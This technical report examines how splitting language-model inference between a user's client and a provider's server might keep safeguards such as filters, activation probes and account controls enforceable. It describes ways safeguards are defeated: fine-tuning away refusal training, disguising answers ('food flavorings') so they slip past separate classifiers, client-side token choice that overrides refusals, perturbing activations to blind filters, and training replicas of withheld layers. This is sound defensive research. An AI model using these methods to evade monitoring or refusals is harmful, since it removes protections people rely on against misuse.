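# Splitting model inference between client and server to keep safety controls enforceable

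## Why split a model: hosted access, open weights and enforceable safeguards

The organisation that owns a large language model, the provider, can either keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it. Hosting the model lets the provider filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, none of which it can do for copies that people run themselves.

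Several designs lie between these two. In split inference, the client (the user's machine) runs some of the model and a server runs the rest. Other designs put the whole model on the user's premises but lock some or all of it inside secure hardware. Either way, the provider keeps at least part of the model out of the user's control, hoping that its safeguards stay enforceable. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, and it is enforceable if the user cannot remove or avoid it while keeping the model's full ability. The user controls the client completely, so a filter that simply runs there is not enforceable.

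### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens and sometimes more than a hundred. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately. Both steps mostly multiply vectors by large tables of weights. The vectors that one layer passes to the next are called activations.

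If h₀ denotes the vectors that enter the first layer and Fₖ everything layer k does, the forward pass is hₖ = Fₖ(hₖ₋₁), repeated up to the last layer. A final table of weights then turns the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. Each pass produces one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes. A key-value cache stores the attention step's results for earlier tokens so the machine doesn't have to recompute them on each pass.

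Layer 21 can run on a different machine from layer 20. To finish the computation, the second machine needs only h₂₀ and the weights of the remaining layers. The cut is the point where the computation passes from one machine to the other. The weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can change them.

### Which safeguards survive publication

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four classes by how much control over deployment each one needs. Safeguards can limit what the model knows, train it to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs, or restrict who may use it. The classes differ greatly in how well they work once the weights are publicly available.

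| Safeguard | Where it acts | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Holds up best, but does not cover information the user supplies |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Still present, and cheap to remove |
| Input and output filters, monitors | Software around the model | The user can leave them out |
| Logging, rate limits, account closure, withdrawal | The provider's control of access | No longer available |

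Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can undo refusal training. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples undo the current methods in minutes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make the work onerous. They also point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

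One competent team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, so most users need no skill beyond downloading it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own sector in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced with Z.AI, a publisher of some of the strongest open-weight models.

How much it matters that someone can remove a model's safeguards depends on how much hazardous knowledge the model has. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complies with. A model that always refuses scores zero, however much knowledge it has, while one that always complies but has no such knowledge scores about 0.25, because the test has four options per question and guessing gets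 a quarter of them right. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. The gap widened with size across two model families ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, roughly as expected, since larger models have more knowledge for their refusals to withhold. The product is only a proxy, because passing a multiple-choice test is very different from carrying out an attack.

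Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered when AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and ran the comparison itself, so the contrast deserves some caution, but the GLM-5.3 result is consistent with what AISI saw in that model's predecessor.

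Filtering training data is a partial exception, because fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge a model never learned. AISI reports joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added later. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that proved ineffective, and they leave open whether filtering can work for abilities such as hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Filtering also removes the ability for every user. A provider that wants to allow it for a vetted security team but not for anonymous strangers needs a safeguard that depends on who is asking, which a file of weights cannot provide.

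Hosted models can also lose their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a host can replace a model that proves unsafe. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this for copies that users already have of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

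### Why users want local models and providers hesitate

Even if hosting keeps the safeguards, users have reasons to run models locally. The most common is privacy, because prompts and documents stay on site. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds control and stability, since a hosted model can change without notice, unlike a downloaded one. Local users can also fine-tune without restriction, and a small model specialised for one task can respond faster than a large remote one. Tse and colleagues also mention use in places without a reliable internet connection.

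Data law also matters. Gomes argues that the practical choice in most countries is between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to an outside provider, with consequences for data protection and national control. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need.

Small models can run on a laptop, but running the largest ones locally is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight data-centre GPUs, costing about $200,000 excluding servers. A design that leaves the client only part of the work therefore has some appeal on cost alone.

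Providers hesitate to publish weights mainly because publication is permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that others can copy and redistribute weights indefinitely, and that licence terms are a weak substitute for control, as when Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Providers also can no longer monitor how people use the model, and publication gives competitors the product of a very expensive training run.

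Staged release delays the problem but doesn't remove it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the full weights. After that, only the safeguards in the weights mattered.

### What a split has to achieve

The withheld part can be kept on the provider's server or in protected hardware, possibly on the user's premises. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which software a TEE has loaded, using a statement signed by the hardware. Together, they might let a provider send encrypted weights to a user's machine and release the decryption key only to software the provider trusts.

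Gomes sees hardware of this kind as the most promising layer for governing open models. Tse and colleagues are less optimistic. In their November 2026 framework, they call cryptographic and hardware methods, such as encrypting the weights and managing the keys on the GPU, conceptually promising for open-weight models, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated them at frontier scale. They also say that training a model to keep selected capabilities in separate modules, which the provider can withhold at release, has so far worked only in small models. These objections concern weights that the provider releases, so they apply less to a split in which the withheld layers stay on a server. The harder question there is what the user can work out from the client side.

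Whatever the hardware, a safeguard attached to the withheld part of the model is enforceable only if the split meets four conditions. We assess each design against these conditions, which do not come from any published standard.

1. The local part is of little use alone. If the client's share can answer well without the server, or can do so after a little fine-tuning, the user will disconnect and the safeguard goes with the connection.
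2. The withheld part takes part in every answer. If the client calls the server only for difficult questions, or only once at the start of a session, everything else happens out of the provider's reach. Since a transformer produces one token per pass, the strictest version of this condition requires the withheld part to contribute to every token.
3. The withheld part sees enough to apply the safeguard. How much is enough varies. A rate limit needs only a count of requests and an account to attach them to, whereas a filter for dangerous content needs the text, or activations from which it can infer what the text is about.
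4. The user cannot rebuild or imitate the withheld part. Every exchange gives the client an example of what went in and what came out, and a user who collects enough examples may be able to train a replica, a substitute model that does the same job. A replica on the user's machine has only the safeguards that its owner chooses to keep.

These conditions are in tension with the reasons for wanting local compute. The third is hard to reconcile with privacy, because a server that can recognise a dangerous request can also learn something about a harmless one. The first and fourth are easier to meet if the provider withholds much of the model, but this raises the provider's costs and leaves less for the user to customise. A split that depends on a remote server also rules out offline use, wherever the model is divided.

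### How far ahead the withheld model is

Splitting a model can restrict only abilities that freely downloadable models lack. Someone who wants last year's capabilities without safeguards can use an open-weight model instead of attacking a partitioned one. The provider is therefore protecting its lead over the best open-weight model, which in late 2026 is a matter of months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the current best open one. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, which may have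 reached these scores earlier.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Using its own index of general capability, the research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. In hacking, AISI found a lag of 4–7 months in July, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

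The lag is even longer for people with ordinary hardware, which can't run the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. If these lags hold, a split aimed at organisations with their own GPU servers protects a new model's advantage for between three and ten months, and one aimed at home computers protects it for perhaps a year.

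## Running some layers on the client and the rest on a server

The most direct way to withhold part of a model is to keep some of its layers on a server. Most research on this approach aimed to protect the user's data, and the method for training a divided model originated in medicine.

### Origins in health data

A single hospital rarely has enough scans to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy rules make it hard to pool them. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed sharing out the neural network instead of the data. In their description, Alice owns the data and Bob owns a supercomputer. Each training step has four parts:

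1. Alice runs some of her data through the first few layers and sends Bob the resulting activations, along with the labels (the correct answers).
2. Bob runs the remaining layers and measures the error.
3. Bob works backwards through his layers, calculating gradients, which show how the error would change if each number changed slightly. He adjusts his weights and sends Alice the gradients at the cut.
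4. Alice carries on backwards through her own layers and adjusts her weights.

Split learning trains a network with some layers on the client and the rest on a server, and it produces the same model as training on one machine. If A is the client's layers and B is the server's, the whole network is F(x) = B(A(x)) wherever the two parts run, and the chain rule lets gradients pass back through B and then A. Several clients, such as hospitals, can take part by training one after another, each starting from the client-side weights the previous one finished with.

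Gupta and Raskar also wanted Bob to control the network's architecture and to keep some of the weights needed to use it afterwards. So letting the provider keep control of the model was a goal from the start, although their security analysis is about whether Bob could reconstruct Alice's data.

Later that year, *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) presented versions for different medical settings. In the simplest, the clients send their labels to the server. Because a label may be a patient's diagnosis, the paper also described a U-shaped version, in which the client holds the network's first and last layers and calculates the error itself.

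They compared split learning with federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the model and a server combines the copies. In image-classification tests with 100 clients, each split-learning client did less than 1% of the computing a federated client did but used twice the bandwidth (6 GB against 3 GB). With 500 clients, it used half the bandwidth (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB). *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found similar accuracy for the two methods on five health datasets, and lists better protection of the model among split learning's advantages.

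### One token through a split model

Split inference needs only the forward half of this procedure and is slightly older than split learning. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) traces it to Neurosurgeon, a 2017 system that divided image models between a phone and the cloud at the point that minimized delay or energy use.

If the model is split once, after layer k, the client turns the text into tokens, looks up their vectors, runs layers 1 to k and sends the activations hₖ to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, scores each token in the vocabulary, picks one and sends it back in a message only a few bytes long.

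The Indonesian gift-recommendation site Untukmu.AI splits Llama 3.1 8B between the customer's device and its own server, according to Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024). The device merges the company's questions with personal data and runs the first of the model's 32 layers. The server runs the other 31 and the output layer, and returns the answer one token at a time. The team chose a split because the whole model was too heavy for customers' devices. Compressing it made its answers worse and still left it too heavy. The company doesn't receive the personal data, but it sees the resulting recommendations and uses them to search its partners' products. Meta gives no speed figures.

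In the U-shaped arrangement, the client holds the model's first layers (the head) and last layers (the tail), and the server holds the middle, so that F(x) = tail(middle(head(x))). The client runs the head and sends activations to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends activations back. The client then runs the tail and picks the next token, so no text passes between client and server.

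The U shape matters even more for training language models than it did for hospitals. Yao and Li explain in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* that the label for each token is the next token, so a client that sends its labels reveals its text. But the U shape doubles the communication in each training step because activations and gradients both cross the network twice, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*.

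Language models also require far more exchanges than image classifiers, which need one per image. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes one exchange for every token of the answer. The first pass, called prefill, sends the activations for the whole prompt at once. During decoding, only the newest token's activation crosses the cut, because each side stores the key-value cache for its own layers. The caches never cross the network, and in Cunningham's system the server keeps a session's cache until the client has been inactive for five minutes.

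If the server stops responding, generation stops at the next token, so the provider can close an account in the middle of an answer. The split therefore meets the condition that the withheld part must be used for every answer, as long as the client's layers can't produce a decent answer alone.

### What the crossings cost

Llama models with 70 billion weights have activations 8,192 numbers wide. At 16 bits per number, each token's activation takes 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB, each time it crosses between client and server. For a 10,000-token prompt, one crossing transfers about 164 MB of activations, although the text itself is only about 40 KB. Uploading the activations takes 13 seconds on a 100 Mbit/s connection.

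In a U-shaped split, the server may have to send back as much activation data as it received. If the client's final layers include attention, the client needs activations for the whole prompt to fill those layers' cache, but it needs only the last token's activation if all it runs is the final table that scores the vocabulary.

During decoding, round-trip delay usually limits speed more than bandwidth does. Sending 16 KB at 100 Mbit/s takes little more than a millisecond, but the client can't start on the next token until the current one has come back. A 20 ms round trip therefore caps the speed at 50 tokens a second, even if computation took no time, and an 80 ms round trip caps it at 12.5. Bandwidth also matters on very slow links, since each crossing takes about 130 ms at 1 Mbit/s.

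Measurements on real hardware also show the delay that long prompts cause. In *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the 7-billion-weight model Vicuna in a plain U-shaped split, with two layers and the output table on the client, a small NVIDIA Jetson computer. With a 2,000-token prompt, the first token took 3.57 seconds to appear, of which communication took 3.20 seconds, computing on the server 0.28 and computing on the client 0.09.

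Compressing the activations helps, but simple rounding makes the model much less accurate. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAC* that rounding activations to 4 bits on a single scale cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on school mathematics problems from 92% to 2%. A few extreme values stretch the scale so far that the other values lose their precision. Their system instead sends the difference between each activation and a reference that both machines already have, such as the activations from an earlier prompt with the same wording. These differences are smaller and more even, so they survive rounding to 4 bits.

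Excluding metadata, the method cut the payload to about 28% of its original size for prompts and 25% for generated tokens, and most benchmark scores changed by less than half a point. At that ratio, the 164 MB prompt would shrink to about 46 MB and upload in under four seconds. In tests on models with 9 to 70 billion weights, over emulated links of 100 Mbit/s for prompts and 1–10 Mbit/s for decoding, the first token arrived 1.24 to 2.72 times sooner on average. The advantage decreased on faster links, and sending the raw activations was quicker on some of them. Yang and colleagues point out that compression doesn't guarantee confidentiality.

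### Speculative decoding

Compression cannot remove round trips, but speculative decoding reduces their number by guessing several tokens ahead. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced it to speed up models that run in one place. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model then processes all of them in one pass, which takes about as long as processing one if the hardware has spare capacity. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself, so every pass produces at least one token.

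The acceptance rule ensures that every token appears with the probability the large model would have given it. Suppose the draft model gives its guess probability q and the large model gives it probability p. If p is at least q, the system accepts the guess. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with probability p/q. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does, in proportion to each token's p − q. The rejections remove exactly the excess from tokens the draft model proposes too often, and the replacements make up the shortfall for those it proposes too rarely.

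In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-weight model produced a 38-token sentence in nine passes with the help of a 6-million-weight draft model. If each guess has an independent chance α of acceptance and the draft model makes γ guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, each pass of the large model yields about 3.7 tokens on average. On a single machine, Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speedup for a model with 11 billion weights. In a split model, each pass of the large model also requires a network round trip. If that takes 20 ms, producing 3.7 tokens per pass instead of one would raise the maximum speed from 50 to about 184 tokens a second. Actual speeds would be lower because these figures ignore all computing and transfer time.

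### Measured systems

Real systems are much slower. Xie and colleagues and Cunningham combined split inference with some form of speculative decoding, as did Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*.

| System | Model | Client | Network | Measured speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 30 Jetson computers sharing a server | Wi-Fi, 5–10 MB/s up, 10–15 MB/s down | First token after 0.38 s (7B) and 1.03 s (13B) at the loads discussed below |
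| Cunningham | Mistral 7B and NeMo 12B | One consumer graphics card | Public internet, round trip about 80 ms | Up to 9.3 (7B) and 8.7 (12B) tokens a second |
| Li and colleagues | A model of the 7B class | Ordinary processor, consumer graphics card or embedded board | Controlled link, 20 ms round trip, 100 Mbit/s | 4.8–11.5 tokens a second |

Xie and colleagues build their draft model from the client's own layers plus a small adapter, which they train to imitate the withheld middle layers. The client keeps drafting while the server checks its earlier draft. It also sends long prompts in chunks, so the server can process one while the next is in transit. At six requests a second, the 7B model's time to first token fell from 0.65 seconds with a plain U-shaped split to 0.38 seconds. For the 13B model summarizing news at four requests a second, it fell from 2.14 seconds to 1.03, and the time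 between tokens fell by three quarters.

Cunningham uses lookahead decoding, which needs no draft model. The system collects short sequences from the large model's earlier guesses at upcoming tokens and tests them when they seem to fit. This raised speed on the 7B model only slightly, from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens a second averaged over different kinds of text, because each exchange yielded only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens. Speed reached 10.5 tokens a second on code, which is repetitive, but did not improve on creative writing.

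Without lookahead, each token took 120 ms: about 77 ms for the network, 26 ms for the client's graphics card and 16 ms for the server's. Cunningham uses this breakdown to estimate speeds for three configurations that nobody ran. The estimate is 15–19 tokens a second at a 20 ms round trip. For larger models at an 80 ms round trip, it is 8–9 tokens a second with 70 billion weights and 4–6 with 405 billion.

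Cunningham also reports 13–17 tokens a second with a different cloud company, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown. The stated round trip was 80–100 ms, and at 80 ms and 1.3 tokens per exchange, the speed would be only about 16 tokens a second even if computing took no time. The instrumented measurements are a safer guide. The choice of cloud company still matters. One that routed its traffic through distant proxy servers reduced the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

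Li and colleagues keep all the transformer layers on the server. The client looks up the token vectors, drafts tokens for speculative decoding and does a small part of the final scoring, using 96 of the activation's 4,096 numbers. With a consumer graphics card on the client, this took 96 ms per token, 46.1% less than the 178 ms for a basic split. With weaker clients, the reduction was 27–29%. Without speculative decoding, the graphics-card version took 126 ms per token.

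Their other main result is a cut of up to 67.4% in the data sent to the client. The server returns its share of the scores for the vocabulary, and when the user wants only English, it leaves out the 70% of tokens not needed for English. There was no saving with mixed languages. Even the reduced message is about 48 KB per token, whereas a 4,096-wide activation takes 8 KB at 16 bits, so much of the saving comes from comparing against a baseline that sends a lot of data.

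Li and colleagues also report that their split beat a fully hosted model, which took 239 ms per token. Cunningham puts typical cloud services at 30–60 tokens a second, or roughly 17–33 ms per token, so this result probably reflects a slow baseline too. Splitting wasn't faster than running locally in Cunningham's tests either, where the client's graphics card could run the whole 7B model at about 39 tokens a second. A split makes more sense for models that don't fit on the client, but Cunningham has only estimates for those. Splitting also saves the provider little computing, since Cunningham's client runs only 4 of the 7B model's 32 layers.

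### What each side has to trust

These systems are designed for a trustworthy client and an untrusted server. Cunningham assumes that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the user's text from what it receives, and Li and colleagues assume much the same. In *From Prompts to Responses*, the attacker is the party that holds the model. Liu and colleagues say split learning for language models is mainly meant to keep data private and reduce the computing load on clients with limited hardware, though they also cover participants who try to plant malicious behaviour in the shared model.

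None of these experiments tested whether a provider could keep users from obtaining the full model. Most used models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Vicuna, Mistral, GLM and Qwen, so a client could have fetched the server's layers from elsewhere. A provider that wants its safeguards to hold has to assume that the client may be hostile, whereas these designs trust the client.

Splitting a model gives the user less privacy when the model's owner also owns the server. Cunningham's case for privacy depends on the server not knowing the weights of the client's layers, because knowing them makes it easier to reconstruct the prompt from its activations. A provider that trained the model knows those weights unless the user has privately fine-tuned the local layers.

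The provider can count tokens and close accounts without trusting the client, because the client can't generate any token without the server. But in the design of Li and colleagues, the client decides how much of the stored conversation the server may use. This is a sensible privacy control, but a safeguard that has to consider earlier messages would need a record of them that the client can't switch off.

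Draft models create another conflict, because the better one predicts the full model, the fewer round trips the client needs, but the more useful it is with the server disconnected. Xie and colleagues train their adapter to imitate the withheld layers, so a provider that shipped such an adapter would be giving users a small replica of those layers. Li and colleagues avoid some of this risk because their draft module needs activations from the server and can't run alone. Lookahead decoding avoids the risk entirely but speeds up inference much less.

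A U-shaped split gives users more privacy than a single cut but is harder for the provider to safeguard. With a single cut, the server picks every token, so the provider can filter the answer much as an ordinary host would, and the client receives only text. In a U-shaped split, the server handles no text, and the client receives thousands of numbers per token from the withheld layers, which give it far more information for training a replica.

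## What the server can see and check

A server that receives activations instead of text can still count requests and close accounts. Screening content is harder because the server has to infer from the activations what the text is about. A server that can do this can also read the user's private documents.

How much effectiveness a safeguard loses depends on which side picks each token of the answer, which is the server in a single-cut split and the client in a U-shaped split.

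| Safeguard | What it needs | Single cut | U-shaped split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limits, account closure | An account and a token count | Work as on a hosted model | Work as on a hosted model |
| Logging | Records that someone can read later | Answers as text, prompts as activations | Activations only |
| Input filter | The prompt | Has to infer it | Has to infer it |
| Output filter | The answer, and ideally the prompt | Has the answer | Has to infer both |
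| Classifier that reads activations | The layers it was trained on | All but the client's first layers | The middle layers only |

Activations are awkward to log because they take up thousands of times as much space as the text they came from. A provider that wants usable logs would do better to recover the text and store it.

### Recovering the prompt

Two studies measured how much of a prompt an attacker can recover from the activations. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied networks whose participants each run some of a model's layers. Their attacker could send its own text through the network and observe the resulting activations, but did not know the weights on other machines. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, assumed that the server has every weight in the model, including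 the client's, as a provider usually would. In both studies, the attacker was "honest but curious", meaning that it followed the protocol and recorded what it received.

| Study | Models | Position of the cut | What the attacker had | Tokens recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2, GPT-2, BERT | After the first layer to after the last | Unlimited queries, text similar to the target's | Over 90% |
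| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2 | After the first layer to after the last | Unlimited queries, text of a different kind | 81–97% |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2 | After the first layer | Very few queries, no text | 87–100% |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2 | After the last layer | Very few queries, no text | 13–33% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3 (0.6–30 billion weights), Falcon3 (1–10 billion) | After the fifth layer | All the weights | 92–100% |

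"Very few queries" means one query token per vocabulary entry. For Phi-3.5, that is about 32,000 tokens, which Luo and colleagues price at four cents.

The activations reveal so much about the prompt because each one depends far more on its own token than on the tokens before it. Luo and colleagues found that activations for the same token cluster together, and that these clusters are well separated in early layers but overlap in later ones. An attacker with many examples can still tell overlapping clusters apart, so splitting the model at a late layer protected the prompt only when the attacker had few examples. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so in principle the text can be recovered.

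The practical problem for a provider is speed. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues needed about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card, for prompts averaging only 36 tokens. (They also estimate 20 to 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, but their measured rate implies ten times that.) Seven minutes is acceptable for investigating an account afterward, but far too long for checking a request before answering it.

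Luo and colleagues' approach, which trains a classifier to predict each token from its activation, took 13 seconds in the same comparison but recovered only 43% of tokens. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, tried it on the same model and recovered about 97%. They attacked activations from the start of the model and trained on text from the same source as the target, which probably explains most of the difference. A provider could arrange both conditions.

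Even when the server can recover most tokens, a filter may lack the words it needs. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) recovered 94.2% of tokens from a small GPT-2 model cut after its sixth layer, but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages in full. A filter can usually identify the topic of a passage with two wrong tokens, but not if one of them was the name of the chemical the passage is about. Recovery also depends on the kind of text. A simpler attack on the same model recovered every token of some templated clinical notes, but only 65% of the tokens in source code, which a filter for hacking requests would often have to read.

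### Classifiers that read activations

A server can also assess a request without recovering its text. Some hosts already use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations as it runs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) trained a probe on Beam, the company's model with about 500 billion weights. The probe has only about 350,000 weights, keeps a running memory of the conversation, and updates a harm score at every token.

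To create training data, the researchers divided recorded sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or safe. This taught the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. They then set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra GPU slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

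A false-alarm rate near 5% would be too high for a filter that blocks requests outright. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that flags only 0.05% of real traffic. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the language model in the second stage reads text, and when inference is split between client and server, the server may have only part of that text.

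Some evidence suggests that probes would work at a split. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) cites evidence that a model's middle layers carry more information about a text than its last layer, and the server holds the middle layers in both arrangements. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes often detected high-stakes or deceptive exchanges earlier than text classifiers did, and with less compute.

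However, nobody appears to have published a test of an activation classifier, or any other content filter, on a model split between a client and a server. Results from hosted models may not carry over, because a hosted user can influence the activations only by choosing words. A user who controls the client can send any numbers, including outputs from altered layers that the classifier was not trained on. The server's layers must still produce a useful answer from those numbers, which limits what the user can send, but nobody has measured by how much.

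### Output filters and the position of the cut

Output filters work best when they check the answer together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could get past Anthropic's earlier system, which checked prompts and answers separately, by having the model disguise its answers. For example, the model called chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the question. The earlier system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 test queries. A classifier that checked each answer together with its prompt had two in 226,000, less than half the rate.

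With a single cut, the server has the text of the answer but only activations for the prompt. Unless the provider also recovered the prompt, a text filter on the server would have the same weakness as the earlier Anthropic system, because it would judge the answer without seeing the prompt. A probe might avoid this problem, since the activations for the answer depend on the prompt.

In a U-shaped split, the last layers run on the client, so the server never receives the final text. The server can still find out which token the client picked, one step late, because each new token goes back through the client's first layers and its activation reaches the server on the next pass. Huang and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the tokens in unprotected responses, about the same share as in prompts.

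When the client runs the model's last layers, it has each token before the server can check it. To check an answer before releasing it, the provider would have to run its own copy of those layers, repeating work that the split was supposed to move to the client. Even then, the provider would know only what the model was likely to produce, because the client chooses the actual tokens. The client can also choose different tokens when the model starts to refuse, so moving the last layers to the client weakens refusal training as well as the output filter.

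Both arrangements also prevent the server from holding back an answer until it has been checked in full. Alfano and colleagues note that a text monitor can inspect a hosted model's output before the user receives it. When the model is split, every token goes back through the client, so the server has to release the answer one token at a time. A filter can stop the answer partway through but cannot retract what the server has already sent. This favours probes, which produce a result at every token, over language models that need a whole passage to assess.

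### Hiding the prompt from the server

Users who want privacy can disturb the activations before sending them, most simply by adding random noise. Fan and colleagues found no amount of noise that both protected privacy and kept the answers useful. With moderate noise on Qwen3-0.6B, 95% of the tokens they reconstructed were still correct. With ten times as much noise, fewer than 4% were correct, but the average quality of the answers, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4, was only 0.54, compared with 3.16 under the weakest noise.

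Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, does better. It sets to zero the numbers in each activation chosen to cause the largest errors in reconstruction. On Qwen3-30B, with half the numbers removed, 48% of the reconstructed tokens were correct, compared with 97% when they removed the smallest numbers instead. The average rating for accuracy and completeness fell from 3.75 with a tenth of the numbers removed to 2.73 with half removed. On a high-end consumer graphics card, PriPert added about four seconds of work per thousand tokens.

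Stronger protection can degrade the model's output or slow it down. Luo and colleagues tested a method that adds noise to the token vectors before the first layer. In GPT-2, it cut input recovery after the first layer from over 99% to 7% or less, but reduced the model's output to nonsense. They also cite an encryption method that takes 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

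Users can install these defences without permission and use them to get around the provider's input filter. The filter is still enforceable in the sense used here if avoiding it makes the answers much worse, because users then lose some of the model's ability. By that standard, noise is not much of a threat, but PriPert might be, because its milder settings reduce quality only slightly.

An example from Fan and colleagues shows why it matters that the server controls the output. The prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films and roller coasters. With PriPert at its strongest setting, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish, but the model still gave a short, relevant answer. An input filter working from the reconstruction would have found nothing, but a server that picked the tokens could have read the answer. The server generates the answers in Fan and colleagues' design,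 so they don't try to hide them. A defence that hid the prompt in a U-shaped split might leave the server unable to read either the prompt or the answer.

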